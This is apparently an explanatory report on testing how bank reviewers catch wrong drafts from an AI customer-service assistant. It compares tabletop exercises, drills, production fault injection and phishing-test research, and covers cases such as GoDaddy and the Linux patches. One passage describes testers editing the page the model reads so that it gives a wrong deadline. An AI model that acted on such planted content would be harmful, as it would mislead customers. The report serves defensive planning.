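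### A faulty model has no goal

An attacker usually has to pass through several stages to reach a goal, so defenders can miss the first email and the stolen password and still catch the intruder before any money moves. A model fault has no harmless early stages, because the first wrong draft that a reviewer approves can mislead a customer.

A 12-week test would therefore be reckless unless altered replies were held back from customers. The fault model's opening rate is 0.8% of the bank's conversations, which would put serious mistakes in about 80 drafts a day, or 4,800 over 60 working days. If reviewers missed half of them, 2,400 wrong replies would reach customers.

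The attackers' persistence also has no equivalent in an accidental fault. When defenders block one route, testers look for another, as a real intruder would. But a routing bug that affects deadlines won't switch to fees because reviewers have started checking deadlines. If organisers made the fault harder to spot whenever somebody caught it, they would be imitating sabotage rather than an accident.

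A single failure also means more in an attack test than in a draft review. One successful break-in proves that a bank has a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one way in. Reviewers miss some mistakes every day, so missing one draft proves very little.

However, some attacks could produce the same wrong drafts as an accident. Testers might prove that they could edit the page on card disputes that the invented bank's model reads, changing the deadline from 60 days to 90. For destructive attacks, the Bank of England allows testers to gain the access they need and stop before they cause damage. If they also stopped before changing the deadline, the bank would learn that a stranger could corrupt its replies, but not whether any reviewer would notice. To find that out, it would need a live exercise in which the page is altered and the replies are held.

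## Should staff be told about an exercise in advance?

The invented bank's staff should know that exercises take place and what the bank does with the results. But if the bank wants to measure how well they notice faults, it should keep the date secret, because people who expect a mistake look harder for one. Suppose a fault puts 400 serious mistakes in the queue, and reviewers who know about the exercise catch 80% of them but would catch only 50% on an ordinary day (both percentages are invented). The bank would expect 80 wrong replies to get through in a real failure, when the number would be 200.

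The argument against secrecy is that the bank has to deceive its own employees, who may stop reporting problems if they feel tricked. In the earlier example, reviewers reported one serious mistake in 20, which gave an 87% chance that at least one of 40 such mistakes would be reported. If resentment halved their rate of reporting, the chance would fall to 64%, and the exercise would have weakened the defence it was meant to test. Staff who believe a failure is real may also take drastic action.

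### Two large phishing studies

The best evidence on surprise tests at work comes from research on phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers test staff with harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who is fooled. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied this practice at a company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied it at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Both studies randomly assigned staff to get the training page or not.

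| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Period | 15 months in 2019 and 2020 | Eight monthly rounds in 2023 |
| Emails per person | Eight | One in each round |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Result of training | 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

The training did little good in either study. At the hospital system, more than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. At the company, some people who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, so they may have become less careful. But only 151 of the 1,000 people sent the questionnaire completed it, and Lain and colleagues did not test compulsory training.

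These results measure the effect of the training page, not the effect of surprise. Everyone in both studies received unannounced emails, including the people who got no training, so the studies can't show whether the emails themselves did harm. They also can't show how much an announcement would inflate a detection rate, because neither study sent announced emails for comparison.

Other results suggest that warnings do change behaviour. Lain and colleagues put a warning at the top of the email for two thirds of the staff, and it cut dangerous actions by about two thirds. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study by Lain's group, in which an email threatening consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training. If a reminder makes people more careful, announcing an exercise probably does too.

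The studies also show how easily a test can mislead the people who run it. At the hospital system, 1.8% of staff clicked on an email about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in spring and the password email in autumn might wrongly conclude that its staff had improved greatly. Microsoft's security software also followed some of the links, and Ho and colleagues had to remove those clicks from the data. The invented bank should likewise check that a person, not a filter, corrected each wrong draft.

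Staff at the company Lain and colleagues studied reported suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, so repeated surprise tests don't always discourage reporting. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. The company had given staff a simple reporting button, and those who were told their reports were correct went on to report more. The bank could also provide a simple button and tell staff when their reports are correct.

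### Google's case for announced drills

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that employers should stop surprising their staff. It compares phishing tests to early fire drills, which sometimes surprised people and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances of surviving a fire. Better doors, exits and sprinklers saved lives, and drills became practice sessions announced in advance.

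Google has to run phishing tests every year under rules such as FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It complains that the tests upset employees and overwhelm its security team with thousands of needless reports. Some tests also require a company to let the emails past its filters, and an attacker could use that exception if somebody forgot to remove it.

Google's alternative is to send an email labelled as a phishing email, with an explanation of what a real one might ask for and instructions for reporting it. The organisers then measure how many people report it and how soon the first report reaches the security team. Google reasons that one prompt report can be enough to start a full response to an attack.

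Google also cites a study with 14,000 participants, evidently the one by Lain and colleagues, as evidence that phishing tests are counterproductive. But that study compared people who got the training page with people who didn't, and sent tests to both groups.

Defenders of surprise tests can reply that Google's drill doesn't measure whether staff would recognise a real attack, because the email reveals that it is a drill. Staff may not mind surprise tests as much as Google suggests. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed them as a chance to learn and stay alert, although people who volunteer for interviews may be unusually favourable to the tests. The extra reports can also be manageable. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, software sorted the reports of emails that weren't part of the study, and people had to handle only about one and a half a day. Organisers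 can also avoid some of the harm. Sophos, a security company, warns against using financial hardship or job security as bait and against punishing people who fail.

The bank could use both methods, first sending every reviewer a draft labelled as wrong and asking them to report it. This would show, without deceiving anybody, whether the reports go to a mailbox whose owner is on leave. Reviewers need to be able to report an obvious mistake before the bank can usefully measure whether they report subtle ones.

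### Three tests that caused harm

In December 2020, the domain registrar GoDaddy sent its employees a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus. The company had already told staff that there would be no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email*. About 500 people clicked. Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus* reports that they learned two days later that they had failed and would have to take security training. In a statement carried by NDTV, GoDaddy apologised but maintained that the test resembled real attacks.

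An employer running a phishing test doesn't have to offer a fake bonus just because criminals do. GoDaddy could have tested the same skill with an email about a parcel. Similarly, when the invented bank's control team writes customer complaints to make an exercise more realistic, it can complain about a wrong deadline without accusing a reviewer by name.

A Linux kernel case is closer to the bank's exercise because it tested people who review other people's work. The kernel is the core of a widely used operating system. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent its developers code changes under false identities to see whether reviewers would accept deliberate flaws. They sent five changes from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers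 did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of the kernel.

The experiment still did a lot of damage. In April 2021 a senior developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the university after more suspicious changes arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* says that the project's advisory board then had to review 435 of the university's contributions again, although the researchers had sent only five changes from the fake accounts. In an apology reprinted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, the researchers admitted to wasting the Linux community's reviewing effort "without its knowledge or permission". Nobody with authority over the reviewers had agreed to the test. A bank that tests its own employees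 has a manager who can approve the test, but the employees may feel much the same as the Linux reviewers.

Hawaii's false missile alert came from a drill whose recorded message contradicted itself. On 13 January 2018, a night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran the drill without warning the officers who send alerts. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, he chose the change of shift to help train the incoming team. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill". NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* quotes the regulator's finding that one officer, by his own account, heard only the second phrase. At 8:07 a.m. he sent a real alert to the whole state. Other officers who heard the recording knew it was an exercise.

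The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that its missile alert was false, and that the public's confusion lasted 38 minutes. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC later advised emergency workers not to use "This is not a drill" in exercises (KPBS, 2018).

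Advance notice would probably have prevented the alert, but so might a check by a second person. The bank can't label its wrong drafts without spoiling the exercise, so it should restrict drastic responses. During an exercise, for example, no one should be able to email every customer about a failure until a member of the control team has confirmed it is real.

### Surprise on hospital wards

Hospitals sometimes run unannounced simulations, in which staff are called to an emergency that turns out to involve a manikin. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared 13 announced simulations with five unannounced ones in the emergency department of a trauma centre in Quebec. Both kinds revealed about one hidden safety problem per session, such as a missing medicine or piece of equipment. This suggests that organisers don't need surprise to check whether equipment works.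 The invented bank could announce a test of its second model and still learn that the model rejects the bank's requests.

The hospital cancelled four of the nine unannounced sessions it had planned, compared with four of 17 announced ones. An average of 8.4 patients left without being seen in the six hours after an unannounced session, compared with 4.3 after an announced one. Surprise may not have been the reason, because the unannounced sessions took staff away from patients, while people came in before their shifts for the announced ones. The hospital also ran only five unannounced sessions, all during the pandemic.

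Most interviewees preferred to know in advance. One nurse said some colleagues walked away when they saw the manikin, to protest their working conditions. In an earlier study cited by Truchot and colleagues, Freund and colleagues compared announced and unannounced sessions and found no significant difference in the stress or learning that staff reported. But both kinds took place on the same day, so the unannounced sessions can't have been much of a surprise.

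Telling staff that a surprise exercise is coming doesn't remove the stress. In a study that *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites, about a third of hospital staff found unannounced simulations stressful and unpleasant, even though they knew that some would take place within a set period. Some hospitals also send actors who pose as patients. *Simulation-based education* warns that a clinician may feel betrayed on learning that a patient was an actor, even after consenting months earlier. The bank's exercise is more like this than a simulation with a manikin, which staff recognize as soon as they reach the bed. Reviewers could work on false drafts for six hours without knowing it.

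### How much should the bank tell its reviewers?

The bank can choose between complete openness and complete secrecy. The assessments in the table are judgements.

| What reviewers know | What the bank can test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The date and time | Whether the fallback and the procedures work | Reviewers look harder than usual |
| Which draft is wrong | Whether a report reaches an engineer | Nobody has to notice anything |
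| That an exercise will take place within three months | Noticing, reporting and the decision to switch models | Some stress, and perhaps some extra alertness |
| Nothing, although their managers know the date | Noticing and reporting | Managers may drop hints, and the bank can't test their own decisions |
| Nothing | Noticing, reporting and the decision to switch models | Reviewers have not agreed to be deceived |

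The three-month notice suits the bank best. Staff in both phishing studies similarly knew that their employer sent simulated emails, but not when. Few people can stay on guard for three months, which is about 60 working days. Attack tests on banks are more secretive, but a reviewer's ordinary mistakes are more personal than a weakness in a network, which is a reason to give staff some notice.

The notice should say that some drafts may contain deliberate mistakes, that the bank will stop those mistakes from reaching customers, and that nobody's score will affect their pay or job. Reviewers should be able to opt out privately, and the proxy can then pass their drafts through without adding mistakes. Those who take part may be more confident than those who opt out, so the organisers should report the number of opt-outs along with the catch rate.

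The bank should tell everyone about the exercise on the day it ends. GoDaddy waited two days, and at the company Lain and colleagues studied, people who did not get the training page were never told which emails were simulated. Each reviewer should get her own results in a private message. If she approved a wrong deadline, she should learn from the same message that no customer received it.

Hospital staff in Ho and colleagues' study were assured that their results would not affect their employment. The bank would lose little by promising its reviewers the same, because each reviewer would see only about 11 injected mistakes in the exercise based on Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, too few to rank individuals fairly.

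### When staff blame a real fault on the exercise

Staff who know that the bank sometimes fakes bad drafts may ignore real ones. Suppose the bank runs three exercises a year and has one real silent failure. A reviewer who assumes that every run of strange drafts is an exercise will be right three times out of four. If the bank ran exercises more often, she would be right more often, and so more likely to ignore a real failure.

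This danger is mostly an inference. Lain and colleagues similarly suggest that staff might come to associate the warnings with training exercises, because the warnings appeared only on simulated emails, but they did not test this. The Linux case shows that people can mistake real work for an experiment, although there it made reviewers more suspicious. The changes that led to the ban in 2021 looked like another experiment, but the advisory board later judged that the researchers had apparently sent them in good faith.

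A reviewer who mistakes a real fault for an exercise may correct the draft without reporting the fault, or even approve the draft because she thinks the bank will stop it anyway. Phishing tests carry less of this risk, because an employee who mistakes a real phishing email for a test will still refuse to click.

The bank should therefore require reviewers to correct and report every serious mistake, whatever they think caused it. This rule makes sense even on the day of an exercise. In the first four hours of the routing-bug exercise, the queue contains 40 injected mistakes and about 200 ordinary ones, so five out of six mistakes are real.

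The control team also has to tell injected mistakes from real ones, which it can do by looking up each reported draft in the proxy's log. If the mistake isn't there, the bank's own model made it. A cluster of mistakes by the bank's model should end the exercise immediately. The team should not answer reviewers who ask whether an exercise is under way, even on days when there isn't one. If it said no on ordinary days and refused to comment during exercises, the refusal would reveal the exercise.

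The bank can check whether exercises are making its staff complacent by counting the mistakes they report. Its normal model makes about 400 serious mistakes a day, and on the earlier assumptions reviewers report 20 of them, or 100 in a five-day week. If they report only 70 in the week after an exercise, the drop is more than twice what chance would typically produce, and the bank should find out why before it schedules another exercise.

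## When is a live test worth more than a discussion?

A live test is worth more than a discussion when a plan depends on an assumption that people can't disprove by talking, and a bad result would change what the organisation does. If the invented bank has already decided to replace its second model, for example, it gains little from an exercise showing that the model doesn't work.

The table compares six methods. In the simulator-style drill, all 40 reviewers work through closed cases for an hour. In the staged game day, 20 reviewers, engineers and managers respond together for three hours to a failure on a copy of the system. Production injection puts wrong drafts in the real queue and holds the replies. The times are all estimates for the invented bank, and the preparation times are little better than guesses.

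| Method | What it can reveal | What it assumes | Possible harm | Preparation | Staff hours to prepare + run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Gaps in authority, contacts and legal advice | People would do what they say | False confidence | 1 week | 10 + 16 |
| Replay | Wrong drafts that get past the software's checks | Old messages resemble new ones | A leak of customers' data | 2 weeks | 40 + 20 |
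| Shadow test | How software copes with today's messages and timing | The copied path works like the real one | A leak, or a live tool left connected | 1 month | 80 + 8 |
| Simulator-style drill | Mistakes that reviewers miss even when looking for them | Reviewers do no worse in a test than at work | 2,500 real messages have to wait | 2 weeks | 30 + 40 |
| Staged game day | A fallback that doesn't work, or a report that goes astray between teams | The copy behaves like production | Staff are away from real work | 6 weeks | 120 + 60 |
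| Production injection | Whether anyone notices and reports a fault on an ordinary day | The hold stops every altered reply | Wrong or late replies to customers | 3 months | 240 + 25 |

Production injection takes few extra hours to run because the reviewers are doing their ordinary work. The 25 hours cover two people checking held replies for two and a half hours each, and a half-hour review with all 40 reviewers the next morning. Most of the hours go into building and testing the proxy and the hold, which the bank can reuse. If each later exercise needs only 40 hours of preparation, three exercises take 395 hours in total, or about 132 each.

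The first live exercise still takes 239 hours more than a tabletop. Suppose a real fault puts serious mistakes in 80 drafts a day for 30 working days, and reviewers miss half of them. The bank then has 1,200 wrong replies to correct, which takes 600 hours at half an hour each. Noticing the fault on the first day would save 580 of those hours. If the bank expects one such failure, the live exercise needs at least a 41% chance of leading to that early detection when a tabletop would not, or it won't save enough staff time to make up for the extra 239 hours. This calculation leaves out any harm the exercise does, as well as customers' losses, which may be a much better reason to run it.

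### What discussion does well

A tabletop is better than a live exercise for deciding who may switch models on a Sunday night, when the bank must tell its regulator, and what it should say to customers who received a wrong deadline. Participants can stop to read a contract, and a lawyer can object to a draft announcement before anyone sends it. They can also work through several failures in an afternoon, whereas a live exercise usually produces one.

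Discussion and simulation also suit disasters that nobody could safely cause. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* describes an exercise in which the UK financial sector rehearsed an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart.

Discussions can miss problems because participants supply the facts from memory, like the engineer in Google's fictionalised example who relied on outdated instructions. Google's live exercises revealed problems that its theoretical ones had missed, but this is one company's account of its own programme, and its staff had more experience by the time of the live exercises. The Quebec hospital study doesn't settle the matter either, because it compared two kinds of live simulation.

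The invented bank could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 20 reviewers to a tabletop and the other 20 to a drill of the same length. Some weeks later, it would test everyone on the same hidden fault. With ten injected mistakes per reviewer, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups' catch rates would be about ten percentage points, so the bank could detect only a large advantage for either format.

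### A rule for choosing

The bank can name the assumption it is unsure about, then use the least harmful method that could prove that assumption wrong. The table applies this rule to five questions.

| Question | Uncertain assumption | Least harmful method |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch off the assistant on a Sunday night? | Somebody on duty always has the authority | Tabletop |
| Will the policy filter block a wrong deadline? | The filter recognises it however the draft words it | Replay |
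| Can staff keep up if the model stops? | A reply takes five minutes to write by hand | Drill with a few reviewers |
| Can the bank move to its second model? | The second model accepts the bank's requests | Test messages from a staging copy |
| Would anyone report fluent wrong drafts? | Reviewers notice and report them on an ordinary day | Drill first, then production injection if they do well |

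Some questions can be answered without a full exercise. Having five reviewers write replies for an hour would be enough to test the guess that each reply takes five minutes. If replies took eight minutes each, the whole team could answer only 300 messages an hour instead of 480, and the managers would know that their plan for an outage was even worse than they thought. One test message would reveal as well as a staged game day that the second model rejects the bank's requests.

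The last question takes two steps because failing an easy test can be enough to disprove an assumption. Suppose reviewers in a drill know the cases may contain mistakes but still catch only 30% of the wrong deadlines. They are unlikely to do better on a busy afternoon, so the bank can start on a remedy, such as showing the correct deadline beside each draft, without running a live exercise. If they catch 90%, the bank still doesn't know how they behave when nobody has told them to look for mistakes, so injecting errors in production becomes worth considering.

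Some assumptions are too dangerous to test. To learn whether customers would notice a wrong deadline, the bank would have to send them one. It should plan as if they wouldn't notice.

The rule's main limitation is that somebody has to think of the assumption first. Until a data centre needed diesel, Google's staff hadn't realised that they didn't know the emergency spending procedure. The bank should therefore also hold an occasional game day on a copy of its system, with no single assumption in mind, so that participants can find out what they have overlooked.

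### What governments are rehearsing

Official AI exercises still rely heavily on discussion. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on the most capable AI models. According to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, the exercises will test how financial authorities respond to AI-driven cyber attacks, and officials will use the results to revise their manuals. Private firms may take part in some of the exercises.

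LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, reports that one scenario might be an attack on AI infrastructure. Its source compares the tabletop exercise to testing pilots in a flight simulator, which is too generous because people at a tabletop don't have to notice the failure themselves.

A tabletop is still a sensible choice for the G7, whose main difficulty is coordinating many ministries, central banks and regulators. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise, on 18 May, that simulated a large cyber attack on all the G7 countries at once, which nobody could safely stage live.

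In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which is made up of MPs, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’* reports that the committee criticised a "wait and see" approach and called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests that would prepare firms for an AI-driven market shock.

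The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" criticism and stressed that existing rules already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, disputed the phrase in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* nevertheless reports that the Bank and the FCA agreed to take steps, and quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

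By November 2026 the Bank of England had announced that its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience would include a scenario involving the most capable AI models (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The test will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. The Bank also scheduled a December exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

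AI could also feature in the Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how the whole financial sector would withstand a hypothetical shock. But Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes a source who said in October that nobody had decided yet whether to include it.

These plans partly meet the committee's request, but they concern cyber attacks, disrupted services and market turmoil. A bank could do well in all of them without learning whether its reviewers would notice a wrong card-dispute deadline.

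Supervisors are also asking questions that a discussion can't answer. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) quotes an unnamed source saying that eurozone banks must make sure they can switch off and restart systems in a controlled way. Under the selection rule, the invented bank would switch its assistant off and on in a staging copy and check that no message was lost or answered twice.

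### Rehearsing a failure that several firms share

A fault at a model provider can affect many firms at once, and a firm that rehearses alone learns little about how the others would react. According to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank of England warned that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software.

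Several firms could rehearse a shared failure without touching the service they share:

1. A coordinator gives every firm's control team the same fault model and start time, such as wrong answers in 16% of conversations from 10:00 on an agreed day.
2. Each firm chooses a mistake that suits its own customers. The invented bank uses the wrong card-dispute deadline, and an insurer might use a wrong deadline for claims.
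3. Each firm runs its own proxy, holds its own replies and can stop at any time. The proxies aren't connected, so an accident at one firm can't spread through them.
4. Each firm records when its staff noticed, whom they told and which fallback they chose.
5. The coordinator combines the results.

The combined results could reveal a problem even if every firm's own test of its fallback had succeeded. Suppose ten banks the size of the invented one take part, and eight decide to switch to the same second provider. Each sends 2,500 requests an hour, so the provider would suddenly receive 20,000 an hour. If it had spare capacity for 12,000, 40% of the requests would fail or have to wait. The banks can calculate this without sending any requests if the second provider tells the coordinator how much spare capacity it has.

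The exercise could also test whether firms warn one another. If each of the ten banks has an independent 30% chance of noticing the fault in the first hour, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A prompt warning from that bank might help the other nine more than extra vigilance by their own reviewers. Each control team would need to record whether its staff noticed the fault before or after the warning. The provider also has to know about the exercise so that it doesn't spend the morning looking for a nonexistent fault.

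Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?*, an opinion article, proposes a similar test for payments. Organisers would make one service unavailable to several fictional firms and use invented transactions. After an hour, and again after a business day, they would count the legitimate payments each firm could complete without weakening its checks. An AI exercise could count correct replies in the same way, so a bank that avoided sending wrong deadlines by not replying at all would score zero.

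The article also suggests a second round in which firms don't know whether they can trust the service's data. In an AI exercise, the coordinator could announce that the provider had repaired its model while the proxies kept altering drafts. This would test whether banks' recovery plans lead them to check the answers before switching back.

Clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers in a market and take over the trades of a member that can't pay, already rehearse shared failures together. EIN Presswire's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* describes how 38 of them rehearsed the collapse of the same imaginary member at the same time in November 2025. Some needed the same experienced traders at the same moment, and some member firms gave optional auctions a lower priority because compulsory work clashed with them. A clearing house that rehearsed alone might have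 found plenty of traders available.

The evidence from this drill is limited because it comes partly from questionnaires that 73 members and clients completed about their own experience. Participants also complained that the imaginary member, which was supposed to be one of the five largest firms, sometimes had too narrow a portfolio for a firm of that size.

American securities firms hold a joint live test every October. They connect to markets from their backup sites and may send test orders, according to *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026) by SIFMA, their trade association. About 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations took part in 2025 (SIFMA, *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test Archives*). Everyone knows the date in advance, as with the compulsory tests under Regulation SCI, so the test can't show whether anyone would notice an unannounced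 fault.

These exercises dealt with a failed member and backup connections. Business Quarter reports that in October 2026 a British industry group also simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. None of these accounts describes an exercise in which AI gave wrong answers at several firms at once, though firms may have run one privately.

Such an exercise would still miss much of what happens in a real shared failure. It couldn't show how the provider's service would cope. Two fallbacks might both depend on the same cloud service without the firms knowing, and the coordinator would count them as separate. A real fault might also affect some users more than others, as Anthropic's 2025 routing bug did. If only two of the ten banks received wrong drafts, the other eight might reasonably conclude that the problem lay with those two.
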